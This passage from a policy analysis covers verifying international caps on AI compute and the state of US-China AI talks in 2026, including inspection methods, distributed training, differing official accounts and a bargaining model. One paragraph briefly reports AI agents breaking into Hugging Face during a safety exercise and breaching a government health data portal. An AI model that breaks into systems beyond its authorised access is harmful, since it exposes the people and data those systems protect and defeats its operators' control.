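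To limit such abuse, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. They also confine their scheme to organisations that use thousands of advanced chips for months, which would spare small developers the cost of inspections. But that exemption is incompatible with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because a developer could exceed the cap in a month with 1,000 H100s.

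### Secrecy and espionage

Inspectors who could examine everything in a data centre could also steal the model. A government might therefore refuse inspections even if it intended to keep the agreement. The monitoring equipment is a risk too, because a foreign state could hide a transmitter in it.

The usual reply is that inspectors don't need to see the secrets. Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that let a developer run an agreed test on private data and prove the result without revealing the data. In Cankaya's draft, the developer feeds selected records into a sealed computer at the monitored site, which outputs only an agreed answer. The confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form.

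Each side would still worry that the other had tampered with the equipment. Cankaya and colleagues address this by splitting the light in the optical cable that carries the hashes, so the developer receives a copy of everything sent to the inspectors and can check that it contains only hashes. Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Guards and random inspections would still have to ensure that nobody rewired the equipment or added a hidden link.

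The locations of data centres are less sensitive than the models inside them. An enemy could use a list of sites to choose targets, but Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the same danger.

False alarms could be more troublesome. If inspectors check a million records a day and a fault spoils one in a million, they will get one false alarm a day on average. If they treat each one as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse, but if they routinely excuse mismatches as malfunctions, a cheater can claim a malfunction too. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for common faults and agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch.

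### Distributed training

Developers may be able to train a model across many small sites connected by the internet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and warns that further progress could make frontier runs much harder to detect within a decade. It is not yet clear whether the method can keep up with the scale of frontier training.

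A hundred containers with 100 H100s each would have as much computing power as a 10 MW data centre, and no container would look unusual from above. If they lost no efficiency, they could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in 29 days. Limiting the sites' internet connections probably wouldn't stop a determined developer, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026).

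But the developer would still have to obtain 10,000 chips, and probably some more to make up for slow connections. A registry that tracks chips from the factory doesn't depend on the chips being in one building. The operation would also need people to install and maintain equipment at a hundred sites, and any of those people might report it.

When declared data centres train a model together, inspectors have to account for an enormous amount of traffic between them. Cankaya suggested in a discussion of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute* that inspectors could treat each cluster as isolated and require an explanation for everything that enters or leaves. Cankaya also expects future data centres to be large enough that developers rarely need to combine them for the main part of training.

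The registry doesn't cover consumer electronics, so it would fail if developers could train dangerous models on them. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might still detect a network of thousands of such devices, because it would probably involve many people.

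## Would the United States and China accept limits?

The American and Chinese governments have talked about AI several times in 2026, but neither has agreed to limit compute. They have agreed to hold a regular dialogue, to warn each other about serious AI incidents and, according to the American government, to keep humans involved in military decisions. A country could merge all its developers into one national project without breaking any of these promises.

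### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China held official talks on AI in May 2024, under President Biden, but then held none for two years, as Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Officials then discussed AI during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

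Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two leaders established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

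Recent accidents show why a channel could be useful. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If agents like these got into a Chinese power grid, the US government would need a quick way to persuade Beijing that the United States had not ordered an attack.

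Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this.

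The understanding is also vague, since an officer with ten seconds to approve a list of targets would still count as "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

The two governments describe the same meetings differently:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
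|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both sides agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Military AI, Shenzhen | Humans always involved in military decisions | Work together to keep AI under human control |
| Limits on compute | None | None |

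The September wording comes from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and from a Chinese foreign ministry statement in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. For Shenzhen, Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both Bessent's words and Xinhua's report of what Xi told Trump. Xi's words are compatible with a rule for military decisions but don't confirm that he agreed to one.

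It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate meeting of officials. Bessent had said that the dialogue would advance in Shenzhen and that the two sides expected to share good ways of testing advanced models before release. The leaders discussed AI there, and The Korea Times had suggested in September that the "next exchange" might simply mean their meeting. But the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

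Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported that Trump told Fox News Xi would come. But on 4 December Trump said only that China would be represented in some way. Trade is likely to take up much of any meeting, because the two countries still have to settle their tariff cuts and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. The AI talks began as part of the trade negotiations, so they could stall if the truce collapses.

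G20 leaders are also due to adopt the Carolina Principles, an American text that all 20 members, including China, backed at a ministers' meeting in September. The principles favour separate rules for each sector and discourage new regulatory bodies, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). A compute agreement, however, would almost certainly need a new body to count chips and inspect data centres.

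### What each government wants

Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed care. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that he gave reporters a blunter reason for refusing limits after the September summit. He said China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead, and that he intended to keep it there.

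Trump's administration accepts some restraints. It examines the most powerful models before release, though testing is voluntary, and in June it temporarily shut down two of Anthropic's models on security grounds. Trump also wrote in September that the government "will rein things in if we have to", according to The Independent News' *Trump-Xi talks go beyond trade* (2026). Outside AI, he has called for three-way arms control talks with Russia and China, according to the White House summary reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). He seems to object to rules that would bind American AI companies from outside.

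In July, Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards, and in Shenzhen he urged the United States and China to work together against AI security risks. In September, he wanted their competition to stay within limits, according to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*. He did not propose a cap on compute in any of these statements or say what China would let foreign inspectors see.

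Trump may be partly right about China's motives, since a country that is behind has an interest in slowing the leader. But the offer could still be sincere, because a Chinese government that feared both losing the race and losing control of AI would have two reasons to want limits. American negotiators could find out how serious China was by proposing a limit that also restricted China.

### Calls for limits from inside the industry

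Some of the strongest demands for restraint come from people who build frontier models. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling on governments to pace frontier AI development. Their main worry was automated AI research.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic followed in September with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to the Indian news agency ANI.

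The second step is harder in a dispersed industry. Fifty competitors would struggle to agree on a pace that five might manage to agree on, and one company that refused could take customers from all the others. Competitors that agree to hold back a product may also break antitrust law unless the government gives them permission. A slower pace could also suit companies already ahead, so a government that wanted to keep the industry dispersed would want to set the terms itself.

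In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity might not keep control of AI systems a thousand times smarter than people. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Other industry leaders disagree. At the G20 ministers' meeting, Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, asked governments to regulate real harm and leave hypothetical risks alone.

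### Would slowing down help China?

The usual reply to such calls is that China would use the time to catch up. Bessent made a version of this argument after Shenzhen, saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

A one-sided slowdown would reduce the American lead. If American developers worked at half speed for six months while Chinese developers kept their usual pace, the lead would shrink by three months, almost half of the six and a half months that the Institute for Progress estimates. The real loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have less to copy.

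How much a country would give up also depends on what "pacing" means. Fist and colleagues, who evaluated the July letter for the Institute for Progress, favour slowing the most dangerous research rather than everything. They would first define the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company passed that point, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the most dangerous research into safety work, or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. The company would keep its chips and could return to the research later.

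They are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the costs. One of their tests for any policy is that it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. A slowdown in the United States alone could easily fail that test, but an agreement that slowed both countries might pass it. So the claim that slowing down helps China is a good argument against the United States acting alone, but it gives little reason not to negotiate.

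### Does a bigger lead make a deal more likely?

Fist and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead over China, partly to gain time to manage risks and partly for leverage in international negotiations. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, similarly thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. But Chan considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

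Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at an event covered by VOA that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. He thought the modest results of the September summit might already be near the most the relationship would allow.

A simple bargaining model, again with invented numbers, shows how both claims could be true. Suppose the benefits of advanced AI are worth 10 points. If the countries race, the winner takes all 10, but each country loses c points from the dangers of racing. If they sign an agreement, they avoid that loss and divide the 10 points. Let q be China's chance of winning the race.

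China will sign only if its share is more than 10q − c, the value it puts on racing. The United States expects 10(1 − q) − c from a race, so it will sign only if China's share is less than 10q + c.

| China's chance of winning a race | c | Least China accepts | Most America offers | Room for a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both governments think 30% | 1 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Both think 10% | 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
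| China thinks 50%, America thinks 10% | 1 | 4 | 2 | No |
| China thinks 50%, America thinks 10% | 3 | 2 | 4 | Yes |

A longer American lead, which cuts China's chance of winning the race from 30% to 10%, gets the United States better terms. It doesn't make an agreement easier to reach, because the gap between the least China would accept and the most the United States would offer is 2 points in both cases. The talks fail when the two governments disagree about who would win, unless both see the race as very dangerous.

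That kind of disagreement is quite plausible now. American officials can point out that the United States has at least five times as much compute as China, while Chinese officials can reply that their models trail by months and their domestic chip industry may improve. A longer American lead would help the talks only if Chinese officials could see it and expected it to last. If they thought a new chip or another advance like DeepSeek's would close the gap, more export controls would mainly convince them that American officials wanted to hold China back.

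China might also refuse because it feared being locked in second place. Japan put up with its smaller naval quota for only 12 years. The model assumes that both countries keep the agreement, but a country that had stopped trying to catch up would have little power to make the leader continue sharing the benefits. Beijing could reasonably demand its benefits early, or in a form that Washington couldn't withdraw. Chips would meet the second demand, but Washington would be reluctant to hand them over because it couldn't take them back.

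There has been little chance to test any of this. The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but Xi still met Trump. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the chip dispute unresolved. The new controls didn't lead to a limit on AI.

### What would make an agreement more likely?

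In the model, the easiest way to create room for a deal is for both governments to take the danger of racing more seriously. An accident could make them do so, and the July break-in at Hugging Face came two months before the leaders agreed on an incident channel. Shared tests of dangerous capabilities would be a safer way. The results would have to convince political leaders as well as scientists, since Trump has said that he and Xi spent little time on the subject in September.

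Acceptance would also depend on the type of limit. Unequal national caps would help the United States most if it wanted to disperse its industry, but they would formally commit China to second place. A per-developer cap might suit China better. At the end of 2025, a cap of one million H100-equivalents on the compute each developer uses would probably have constrained three American developers and few or no Chinese ones, because many companies share China's smaller total.

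Washington would probably call such a cap one-sided. But an American government that had decided to disperse its AI industry would impose the cap at home anyway. If China signed too, the United States would give up nothing more and would gain some protection against a Chinese merger. The current administration has no such policy, so for now it would see the cap mostly as a burden.

Officials would also need to prepare any agreement carefully. According to a CNN analysis relayed by the Greek site Newsbomb, Chinese diplomats usually want long negotiations before a summit so that leaders know the result in advance. A compute agreement would take more work than most, because the two sides would have to agree on what counts as a chip, a training run and a developer, and the methods for verifying compliance are still immature.

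The agreement would also have to outlast the people who signed it. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a cap on compute would be of little use to China unless the next president kept it.

### Would a smaller first step help?

Incident reports are the most likely next step, since both governments have already accepted the idea. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need a domestic system that made large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments could then agree on a threshold for notifying each other and have technical staff handle the notifications, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. In the United States, a bill introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to report critical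 safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models used only internally.

These reports could stop an accident from turning into a military crisis, but they would do little to keep an industry dispersed. A government thinking of merging its developers wants to know how much compute its rival has pooled, and a report about a runaway agent wouldn't include that. The report might add to the government's fear if it showed that the rival's agents were unexpectedly capable.

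Declaring data centres would address the fear more directly. Each country would list its large sites, the number of chips at each, and the organisations using them, and update the list every three months. If China began moving its compute into one project, the United States would find out within about three months, provided the declarations were honest. It could therefore wait for evidence of a merger before starting its own, and would lose only a few months.

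The benefit of declarations depends on what each government wants. In the stag hunt version of the two-state game, a state will disperse if it thinks the chance that its rival will disperse is above one half, so declarations that raised its estimate from 40% to 60% would change its policy. In the prisoner's dilemma, declarations would not change either state's policy.

Declarations would also be easier for Trump to accept than a cap. Two governments can exchange lists without creating a global regulator or slowing any company. But the lists would have to include the users of rented chips, because a list of only sites and owners would miss a national project that leased its compute from a dozen companies. American cloud companies treat their customer lists as commercial secrets, and Chinese cloud companies might have to reveal which of their customers the state controls.
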